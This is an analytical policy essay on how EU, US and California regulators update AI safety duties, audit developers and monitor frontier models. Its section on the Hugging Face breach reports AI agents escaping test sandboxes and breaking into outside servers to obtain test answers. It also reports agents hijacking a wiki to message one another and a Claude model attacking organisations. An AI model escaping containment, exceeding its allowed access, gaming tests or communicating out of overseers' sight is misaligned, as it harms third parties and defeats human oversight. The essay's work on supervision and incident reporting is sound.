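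At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the companies and the AI Office discussed monitoring models after release, web crawlers and copyright, and "marginal-risk" clauses. A developer puts such a clause in its safety framework so that it can consider going further with its own models if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe one. CADE reports that the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This was the closest the meeting came to producing a regulatory expectation, but it was advice to the companies concerned and left open what counts as exceptional.

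Companies also describe their practice in public. Shortly before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such accounts help a regulator compare developers, although each company chooses what to include.

Signatories can also refuse later changes to the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission sends them any updated Code to sign, and they may withdraw at any time. A company that refuses a stricter text then has to show compliance by other means.

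### European standards and their delays

Technical standards should provide more certainty than a discussion forum, but they take much longer to produce. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work on AI to a joint committee, JTC 21. National experts draft a standard by consensus, put it out for public comment and revise it, and then the national members vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only that citation creates a presumption of conformity.

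The Commission originally wanted the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including letting some standards skip the final vote if they did well at the public comment stage. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules, which gives everyone more time.

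None of this work covers the duties for models with systemic risk. Well after the Code took effect, the Commission had not requested a standard for those duties. Developers have no official technical standard to follow when evaluating their most capable models, and may not have one for years.

Seeking consensus slows the committees down, but it also gives their standards authority, because a text that rival companies and national delegations have all accepted is unlikely to contain impossible requirements. The text may still not reflect everyone's interests. Prović observes that standards bodies usually allow limited public input, and participation fees can keep smaller organisations out. Gipiškis and colleagues tried to address part of this problem by placing their catalogue in the public domain, so that committees could copy from it.

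Relying on standards this early has a deeper problem. In a mature field, engineers can often look up an acceptable level of risk in a standard that legislators have approved, but Gipiškis and colleagues warn that nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI. They add that deciding how much risk to accept is partly a moral judgement, and that a developer's safety engineers and managers should not make that part alone because it depends on what society finds acceptable.

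### The White House accord

The United States relies on companies' own practice more openly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

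The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the audits have no completion deadline.

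The press quickly called this self-policing. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) used the phrase "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticized the arrangement more specifically. Under a headline about a "giant loophole", Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor can check whether the company meets them, but has nothing to compare them with to judge whether they are good enough.

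The accord may still affect what the EU expects. If six leading developers adopt similar controls, those controls become strong candidates for "best practice" under the Code, and the state of the art would have to go beyond them. But the two groups of companies only partly overlap. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not on the Commission's list, while Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code but not the accord. "Industry practice" could therefore come to mean different things in Washington and Brussels. The accord also may not stay voluntary. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering giving it legal force.

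### Low benchmarks and shared blind spots

The main objection is that developers who set the benchmark can keep it low, even without colluding. Marginal-risk clauses are one way the benchmark could slip. Suppose developers accept a new model if it is at most 5% riskier than the riskiest model already on the market. If ten releases in a row use the whole allowance, the risk of the riskiest model rises by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every company followed accepted practice.

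Developers may also all make the same mistake in good faith. Suppose five companies test for a dangerous ability, and each test has a 30% chance of missing it. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five companies use the same test and it fails for the same reason each time, the chance is still 30%, and agreement among the five is no stronger evidence than one company's result. A standard that adopted the test would spread the flaw to companies that might otherwise have chosen a different method.

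Defenders of industry practice can answer the worry about low benchmarks by pointing out that practice can guide a regulator without binding it. Courts have long treated custom this way. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because neither tug had a working radio that could have received the weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices. The AI Office can do the same, and its discouragement of marginal-risk clauses suggests that it is willing to. It could also look to the most careful developers instead of the average, so that one company's improvement would raise the expectation for all. However, a company may then hesitate to try a new safeguard if success would turn it into a duty.

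Their reply on blind spots is less convincing. Competition among developers does not help if none of them knows that the test they all use is faulty. Outside experts read many of the same papers as developers and can share their mistakes, so adding outsiders does not guarantee independent judgement. But outsiders who use different methods and have no product to release make it more likely that somebody will notice the fault.

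If industry custom is only a guide, someone has to receive and judge the evidence against it, which brings this view much closer to Eder and colleagues' proposal. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. The industry-practice view treats a common method as adequate until someone shows otherwise, while the proposal allows a better method to become the state of the art on its own merits. Under either approach, a regulator would probably conclude that trials with 30 volunteers per group are too small if the effect that matters is a doubling of the success rate, because nobody can dispute the arithmetic. The approaches would lead to different results on whether untrained volunteers are a good guide to what real attackers could do. The evidence on that is open to argument, so a regulator that follows industry practice would let developers carry on as before.

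## The case for changing expectations only by formal revision

A third view is that developers should owe a new duty only after a body with the authority to adopt it has published a new text. The AI Office may still learn from companies, academics or its Scientific Panel. Under the other two views, in which the regulator follows industry practice or outside science, a developer's duties can change without any amendment.

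Hardly anyone in the European debate argues that expectations should change only by formal revision, but many people hold parts of that view. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter said in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they wanted regular reviews to give developers predictability. Prović also asks for a formal updating mechanism with a predictable timetable. Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act is as much about authority as about cost. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, report that some experts also think the Code overstretches the Act.

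The fullest statements of this view come from outside AI. Hester Peirce, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, dissented in 2023 when her agency penalised the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, arguing that enforcement cases are neither an efficient nor a fair way to tell a new industry what the law is. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued more generally in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that people cannot follow rules that are secret, unclear or retroactive, or that change too often to plan around.

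### Fair warning, accountability and the courts

Foreseeability matters most when a mistake is expensive. For a developer with worldwide revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be €1.5 billion. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside findings that two television networks had broadcast indecent material. The regulator had toughened its policy on isolated swear words and brief nudity after the broadcasts, and had not warned the networks. The statute's ban on "indecent" material had not changed, much as the term "state of the art" stays the same in the AI Act.

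Developers in the EU are already learning from enforcement what the regulator expects of them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, and that the requests reveal its expectations. A company is better off learning these from a request than from a fine, but only the recipients get the requests, and other companies have to rely on lawyers' accounts of them.

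EU law already gives developers some protection against unforeseen expectations. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a company that could not have known of a new expectation has a good argument that it was not negligent. But the EU courts expect large companies to take professional advice about what a broad rule means. The argument from foreseeability therefore shows that developers need a warning, though not necessarily through an amendment.

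The argument from democratic accountability is that legislators should make the most important decisions. Under the EU treaties, they may delegate to the Commission only the "non-essential" elements of a law. In the Kalkar case, the German constitutional court held that parliament must make the fundamental decisions itself. It added that parliament may have to reconsider them if developments it could not foresee undermine their basis.

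In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that AI agents, which pursue complex goals with little human oversight, have put the AI Act in a similar position. The Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and they conclude that policymakers must "change course, and soon". Oueslati also co-wrote the memo that proposes the standing process. The two positions are compatible because a standing process can improve how developers test for a risk the Act covers, but it cannot add a duty the Act does not impose.

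This argument also counts against the Code. Independent experts wrote it and no parliament voted on it. Torchio and Goodger point out that no EU legislation regulates how such codes are drafted, and that experts in the working groups complained of a lack of transparency in the final months. Anyone who wants elected legislators to make the important choices should be nearly as uneasy about a revised Code as about an announcement from the AI Office.

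Informal changes could also treat developers unequally. A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has no seat at the Signatory Taskforce meetings that CADE describes, although it has the same duties under the Act. Under a binding act that applied to everyone, all developers would learn of the same expectations on the same day. A revised Code would achieve this only partly, because it commits only the companies that sign it.

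The strongest of the four arguments is that formal revision makes it easier for developers to go to court. A company directly affected by a binding EU act can ask the EU courts to annul it, normally within two months. It usually cannot do this with guidance. In 2018 the Court of Justice refused to examine Belgium's challenge to a Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not binding. Banks have sometimes got around this problem by suing a national regulator that applied EU guidelines, but national regulators do not supervise general-purpose models. A developer that thinks the AI Office has misjudged the state of the art may therefore have to ignore the guidance, wait for a fine and appeal against that. The Court can cancel the fine, but few companies would want to take that risk. The AI Office can give fair warning without a formal act, but a formal act would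 make it easier for developers to get a hearing before they are fined.

### The EU's formal routes

The AI Act offers several ways to change or clarify what developers must do.

| Route | Who acts | What triggers it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the Code, Article 56(8) | AI Office and drafters, then each signatory | New technology, new risks or experience with the rules | Review at least every two years; the first Code took 11 months |
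| Common rules, Article 56(9) | Commission, with a committee of member states | A finding that the Code is inadequate | No set period |
| Common specifications, Article 41 | Commission, with a committee of member states | Standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard | No set period |
| Delegated act on thresholds, Article 51(3) | Commission; Parliament or Council can block it | Technological change | Usually three to six months after adoption |
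| Guidelines, Article 96 | Commission | Its own initiative, or a request to update | No set period |
| Amendment of the Act, with or without a review under Article 112 | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council adopt | A review or political pressure | Eight months for the 2026 amendments |

The EU AI Act sets no timetable for revising the Code, but the European Commission has promised to review it at least every two years and says that the AI Office may propose a streamlined process. The first review is due by July 2027, counting from the Code's publication, and does not have to lead to a revision.

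No revision appears to have begun. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the November meetings of the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which covered subjects such as enforcement and recent technological developments, and mentions no work on a new text. A revision that began in July 2027 and took as long as the original would be ready in June 2028. The safety chapter's drafters thought later reviews could be less thorough than the first.

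Official assessment need not add much to that time. Reed Smith (2026) reports that a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, appeared on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board found it adequate before 2 August, when the first of the duties it covers began to apply.

Some changes require a new text because even good guidance could not make them. For example, Torchio and Goodger want developers to send the AI Office interim Model Reports before release, but the Code normally requires a report only by the day of release. Advances in the science of evaluation would not make the present wording require those interim reports.

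The Commission could set common rules or common specifications through implementing acts. A committee of member states votes on the drafts. Common rules would bind all developers of general-purpose models, but the AI Office would first have to find the Code inadequate, and the Commission would then be reversing its endorsement of a text that companies have relied on. Common specifications would give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity, as a harmonised standard would. But the Commission can adopt them only after the standards bodies have failed to meet a request for a standard, and it has not yet made such a request for these duties.

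The Commission could once have taken a simpler route by approving a code and giving it "general validity within the Union", but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power. The AI Act never explained what general validity meant for a company that had not signed, but this was the only route that might have extended the Code to every developer without the Commission first declaring it inadequate. Its removal therefore made equal treatment less likely.

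The European Commission (2025) cites the threshold for systemic risk as a part of the AI Act that it can change itself, through a delegated act. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for instance because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The delegated act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object.

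This power changes which developers have the heavier duties, but not what those duties require. Other delegated powers cover the criteria for designating a model and the information developers must document. None of these powers allows the Commission to specify which evaluation of a dangerous capability is good enough.

The European Commission's guidelines explain how it reads the law and do not bind the courts. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a less formal interpretive report, gives developers a detailed checklist for assigning responsibility for risk within the company. Supporters of formal revision can accept a document that explains an existing duty but not one that enlarges it, and a long checklist can easily do both.

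Under Article 112 of the Act, the Commission must check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. It can propose amendments at any time, as it did with the Omnibus.

The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), is dated 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council gave its approval on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the final text was published on 24 July, about eight months after the proposal. The AI Act took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024. The Omnibus is probably a poor guide to how fast legislation normally moves, because legislators were hurrying to postpone rules that would otherwise have applied on 2 August. They left Articles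 51 to 55 unchanged, so the systemic-risk duties still have their 2024 wording.

### California's annual review

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the legislature to approve even a change to its threshold for coverage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

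SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider the thresholds used in federal law and international standards. It must also consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. The department reports to the legislature, which alone can change the definitions.

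The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature acted on them that year, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028.

This arrangement is more cautious than the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That earlier bill would have had a state agency set the computing threshold by regulation from 2027. After the veto, Newsom asked for expert advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended creating ways to change thresholds over time, including replacing the measure itself if necessary. SB 53 provides for regular advice on changing the threshold but leaves the decision to elected legislators. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can change the threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects.

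The annual review covers only who must comply. On risk management itself, SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and to review their frameworks every year. A company can therefore change its own obligations by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Companies can foresee their obligations much more easily here, because they know what they have promised. But California uses formal revision for the law's scope and something close to industry practice for its content, so its experience cannot show whether formal revision could keep a demanding EU-style testing duty up to date.

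### What legislators have already delegated

The main objection to the formal-revision view is that EU legislators have already authorised the changes. Parliament and the Council could have listed the required tests in Article 55, but they chose "state of the art", knowing that what it required would change. If a developer could keep using its 2025 tests until somebody amended the text, the phrase would mean "the state of the art in 2025", and the legislators' choice would have achieved nothing. Signatories have an especially weak objection because they also accepted the Code's definition.

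The Omnibus strengthens this objection. It added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban was made the way formal revisions should be: elected legislators debated it and published it about four months before it took effect on 2 December 2026. But it still depends partly on whether a developer has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work, so the formal revision created another standard that can change without amendment.

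The objection succeeds against the strict version of the view. But the view's supporters can reply that the legislators delegated the updating without saying who announces a change or when it takes effect. If nobody announces a change, a developer may first learn of it when fined. A more modest version of the view would therefore let the AI Office update testing methods without an amendment, provided it publishes a dated decision with reasons, addresses it to all developers and applies it only to later tests. Legislators would still decide which risks the law covers and how much risk is tolerable. The European Commission accepts that the Code will need periodic updates despite its flexible wording, so continuing interpretation does not remove the need for formal revision.

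The modest version would let a regulator object to the trials with 30 volunteers per group without a formal revision. A competent company could work out for itself that such a trial is too small to detect a doubling reliably, so the objection would not create a new duty. Requiring 290 people per group would need a formal revision, because it presupposes a decision that a rise of only ten percentage points is dangerous. On this view, somebody with the authority to make that decision has to make it openly before any developer can be at fault for ignoring it. Without new legislation, however, the Commission could bind every developer to such a figure only if the AI Office first found that the Code, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, was inadequate.

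## Whether a regulator can find the gaps

A regulator can only object to trials with 30 volunteers per group if it knows that developers run them. Eder and colleagues therefore start their cycle with monitoring. Monitoring is also necessary under the rival positions, because a regulator that follows industry practice has to notice when the practice fails, and legislators have to know what to revise. The AI Office has had formal powers for only four months. Its short record so far suggests that it can find weaknesses in a developer's plans by reading them, but learns how well the developer carries them out mostly after something has gone wrong.

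### What reaches the AI Office

Nearly everything the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that built it, mainly in four forms.

| What the AI Office receives | When | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | After the developer adopts or changes it | Which risks the developer plans for, its criteria and who is responsible | Whether staff follow the plan |
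| Model Report | Normally by the day of release | Which tests the developer ran and why it found the risk acceptable | Results the developer left out, and models it never releases |
| Serious-incident report | Within days, for the gravest kinds | A failure that has already done harm, and the response to it | Failures that nobody noticed or that the developer did not consider serious |
| Answer to a request for information | By a date the Commission sets | Specific facts, with a possible fine for a misleading answer | Anything the Commission did not think to ask |

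From these documents, a regulator can more easily spot a flaw in a method, such as a trial that is too small, than a flaw in how it was carried out, such as a poor choice of volunteers.

Developers also make choices that they don't have to disclose as choices. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers show these choices without telling them which to make. That would make companies easier to compare, although the AI Office would still depend on each company to describe itself honestly.

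Less formal contact can give regulators some of the information that documents leave out. The European Commission says that the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025 to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, these talks have been the Office's primary tool, and the Office will use its formal powers where the talks prove insufficient. An engineer may explain in conversation what a report covers only superficially, but the company still decides whom to send and what information to volunteer.

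A few channels bypass the developer. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. If staff are ignoring a Framework, the AI Office is most likely to learn of it from a whistleblower, but it can't plan its supervision around somebody coming forward.

In November 2026 The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for instance about computing power and evaluation results. According to Uuk's summary of their open letter, the most demanding duties currently depend on the developers' own declarations. Article 92 of the AI Act already lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, but how often it can do so depends on its staff.

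### The people available to check

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported five days before the enforcement powers began that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported 38 in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier said in a parliamentary reply that the AI safety unit had more than 40 staff, out of over 140 in the whole AI Office. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes her as saying that most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The three figures probably cover slightly different groups.

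If 5 to 15 developers owe the systemic-risk duties, as the Code's drafters assumed, 36 people is about two to seven per developer. That is enough to read every Framework and Model Report closely and ask informed questions, but far too few to repeat the developers' tests routinely, since a single large uplift trial needs 580 volunteers and people to run it.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the Office significantly under-resourced and says that few outside evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so hiring contractors would be of limited help. It cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

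The Commission is recruiting. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for compliance and for the most advanced models employ a total of 71 people, and that about 40 more posts should open in 2027. Even if all of them are filled, the total of about 111 will be well short of 160, and some of those people will work on other parts of the Act.

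Senior scientists have been harder to find than junior staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, but still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The Commission had filled the post by the time enforcement began, and its press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, profiles Professor Abate, a specialist in the verification and control of AI systems.

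### Two attempts to measure gaps from outside

The AI Office has so few officials that it has reason to use outside surveys of the field. Two surveys from 2025 quantified the gaps, one in developers' plans and the other in their tests.

The survey of plans came from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

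Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
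| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall ceiling equals the plain average of the four parts, which suggests that each part counts about equally. The choice of weights has little effect on the result; counting governance twice, for example, would raise the ceiling only to 58%.

A regulator that compared developers only with one another would see the 36 points between the median and the ceiling, because some company already does each of those things. It would miss the 46 points above the ceiling, which no company has achieved. In risk analysis, the part closest to the Code's rules on evaluation, it would miss 61 points out of 100.

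The 61 points may not all be real gaps. Some of the missing practices may not suit AI, and the benchmark comes from a framework that SaferAI's own researchers helped to write. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also list three limits of their method: a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, the scores measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and scoring involves judgement.

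Some of the detailed findings are harder to explain away. Most companies scored near zero on plans to look for previously unknown risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and most companies described research directions instead of measures.

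In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), researchers in Italy, took the Code's list of capabilities and tendencies that can make a model dangerous and examined which of them public benchmarks cover. They chose five benchmarks in common use, based on the documentation of five large developers, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. A language model sorted the questions into 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. Human experts labeled a sample of 597 questions to check the sorting.

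On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research autonomously.

The zeros are more informative than the percentages. Many questions could fit several categories, so another judge might have divided them differently, but no judge would find a test of self-replication among multiple-choice questions about law and medicine. The zeros prove little about the developers, though. The general-knowledge benchmark MMLU supplied 59% of the questions, and Prandi and colleagues left out purely technical tests such as those for coding. Developers also run other evaluations of dangerous capabilities, often in private. Prandi and colleagues reasonably conclude that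 public benchmarks alone are insufficient evidence of compliance.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a gap like the ones these surveys had described caused real damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the most detailed account.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. The agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps) were meant to work in isolated environments, mostly without internet access. In late May, an internal team saw an agent get online anyway. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed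 the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The leaders who handled the outage did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

Some agents, stuck on very hard test questions, then looked for the answers elsewhere. Starting on 11 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and gained full control of at least one. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, on 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm that led to the discovery. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, then notified Hugging Face and made its role public the next day.

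The breach therefore began about six and a half weeks after someone at OpenAI first saw the underlying problem. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI has called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic had a similar problem that summer, when its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

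The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said the topics were external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI published its technical report two days after the requests went out, and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its brief in September.

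By mid-October the AI Office was examining the two companies' incidents directly. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the European Commission had also convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. According to Uuk, in November the Commission went on to ask the companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

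*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

Other incidents show how uncertain the reporting duty is. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. It also filed a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when that report arrived, although the Act requires reports "without undue delay". A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal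 report on a third event, the RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The law does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Commission may lack authority over the setting in which both companies' agents escaped. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape their testing environment. Lawyers have argued that the exclusion puts these cases outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

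*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) takes the other side, arguing that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. In support, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Developers must also notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". However, a recital cannot override an article, and the duty to notify the Commission about a model does not require developers to contain it.

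The answer may differ between the two OpenAI models involved. The exclusion covers only testing done before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI can hardly rely on it for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, which customers already use. The research model that did most of the damage is a much harder case because OpenAI never meant to release it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

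If the lawyers who favour a wide exclusion are right, the AI Office loses sight of models when they are both capable and lightly restrained. OpenAI ran these evaluations with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to learn what the models could do. Developers have good reasons to test that way. California avoided part of this problem because its law requires large developers' frameworks to cover internal use as well, as Stelling and colleagues note.

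### Whether monitoring or the incident found the gap

At OpenAI, the test environments failed to contain the agents, and warnings did not reach the people who could have stopped the evaluation.

Outsiders had come close to identifying both problems in general terms. Eleven months before the breach, Prandi and colleagues had shown that common benchmarks didn't test for evading oversight. Seven months before it, Stelling and colleagues had found that safeguards against loss of control were poor and that most companies had neither an internal audit function nor a senior executive for risk, which help warnings reach a company's leaders. The research organisation METR had gone further, according to The Decoder, by documenting in its Frontier Risk Report dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. A regulator that read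 all this in June 2026 would have had good reason to ask every developer how it contained its agents.

Only people inside OpenAI could have known that containment had already failed there, and the specific gap became public because of the damage at Hugging Face. There is no public sign that the AI Office learned of it earlier, despite a year of compliance dialogues. The Office had no power to compel an answer until August, so the episode tests voluntary disclosure more than the current system.

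Suppose the AI Office had been able to use the new powers in mid-June to ask formally whether any model had reached the internet without permission. An honest compliance officer might have answered no, because the team that saw it happen had not made clear to senior colleagues how significant it was. A request for the underlying records, such as every alert the monitoring tools had raised in the past 90 days and what staff did about each one, would have been more likely to reveal the incident, but 36 people would have had a great deal of material to read.

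The incident did improve the monitoring that followed. The August requests to developers around the world covered containment, so if another company has the same weakness, the AI Office may now find it before anyone outside is hurt. Eder and colleagues' first step can work this way, with the regulator using an accident to decide where to look. But a process that starts only after an accident cannot protect anyone from the first one, and for some of the risks the Act covers, the first accident could be very large.

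### How drug regulators turn reports into signals

European medicine regulators have the most developed system for finding harms that earlier tests missed. They need one because a clinical trial with 30,000 participants will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 100,000.

The system starts with reports of suspected side effects from doctors, pharmacists, patients and companies. The person reporting doesn't have to prove that the medicine caused the side effect. Companies must send serious cases to EudraVigilance, the EU's central database, within 15 days and less serious ones within 90. The database receives more than a million reports a year, in a standard format with a shared medical vocabulary.

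Analysts at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and in national agencies search these reports for a "signal". EU law defines this as information that suggests a new link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that is likely enough to justify checking. One common tool is the reporting odds ratio:

$$\text{ROR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

Here *a* is the number of reports that mention both the medicine and the event, *b* is the number that mention the medicine but not the event, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other medicines. In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 reports about a new medicine mention a blood clot, compared with 2,000 of a million reports about other medicines. The ratio is (20/980)/(2,000/998,000), or about 10. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 16, which is far enough above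 1 to deserve attention.

A high ratio may only reflect publicity, since people report more of what they have read about. An expert therefore reviews the individual cases. If the evidence supports the signal, either a lead member state or a designated member of the EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), normally has 30 days to confirm it. PRAC considers and prioritises confirmed signals at its monthly meetings, and usually gives the manufacturer about two months to supply more data. It may then recommend a new warning, a further study, restrictions on use or no action.

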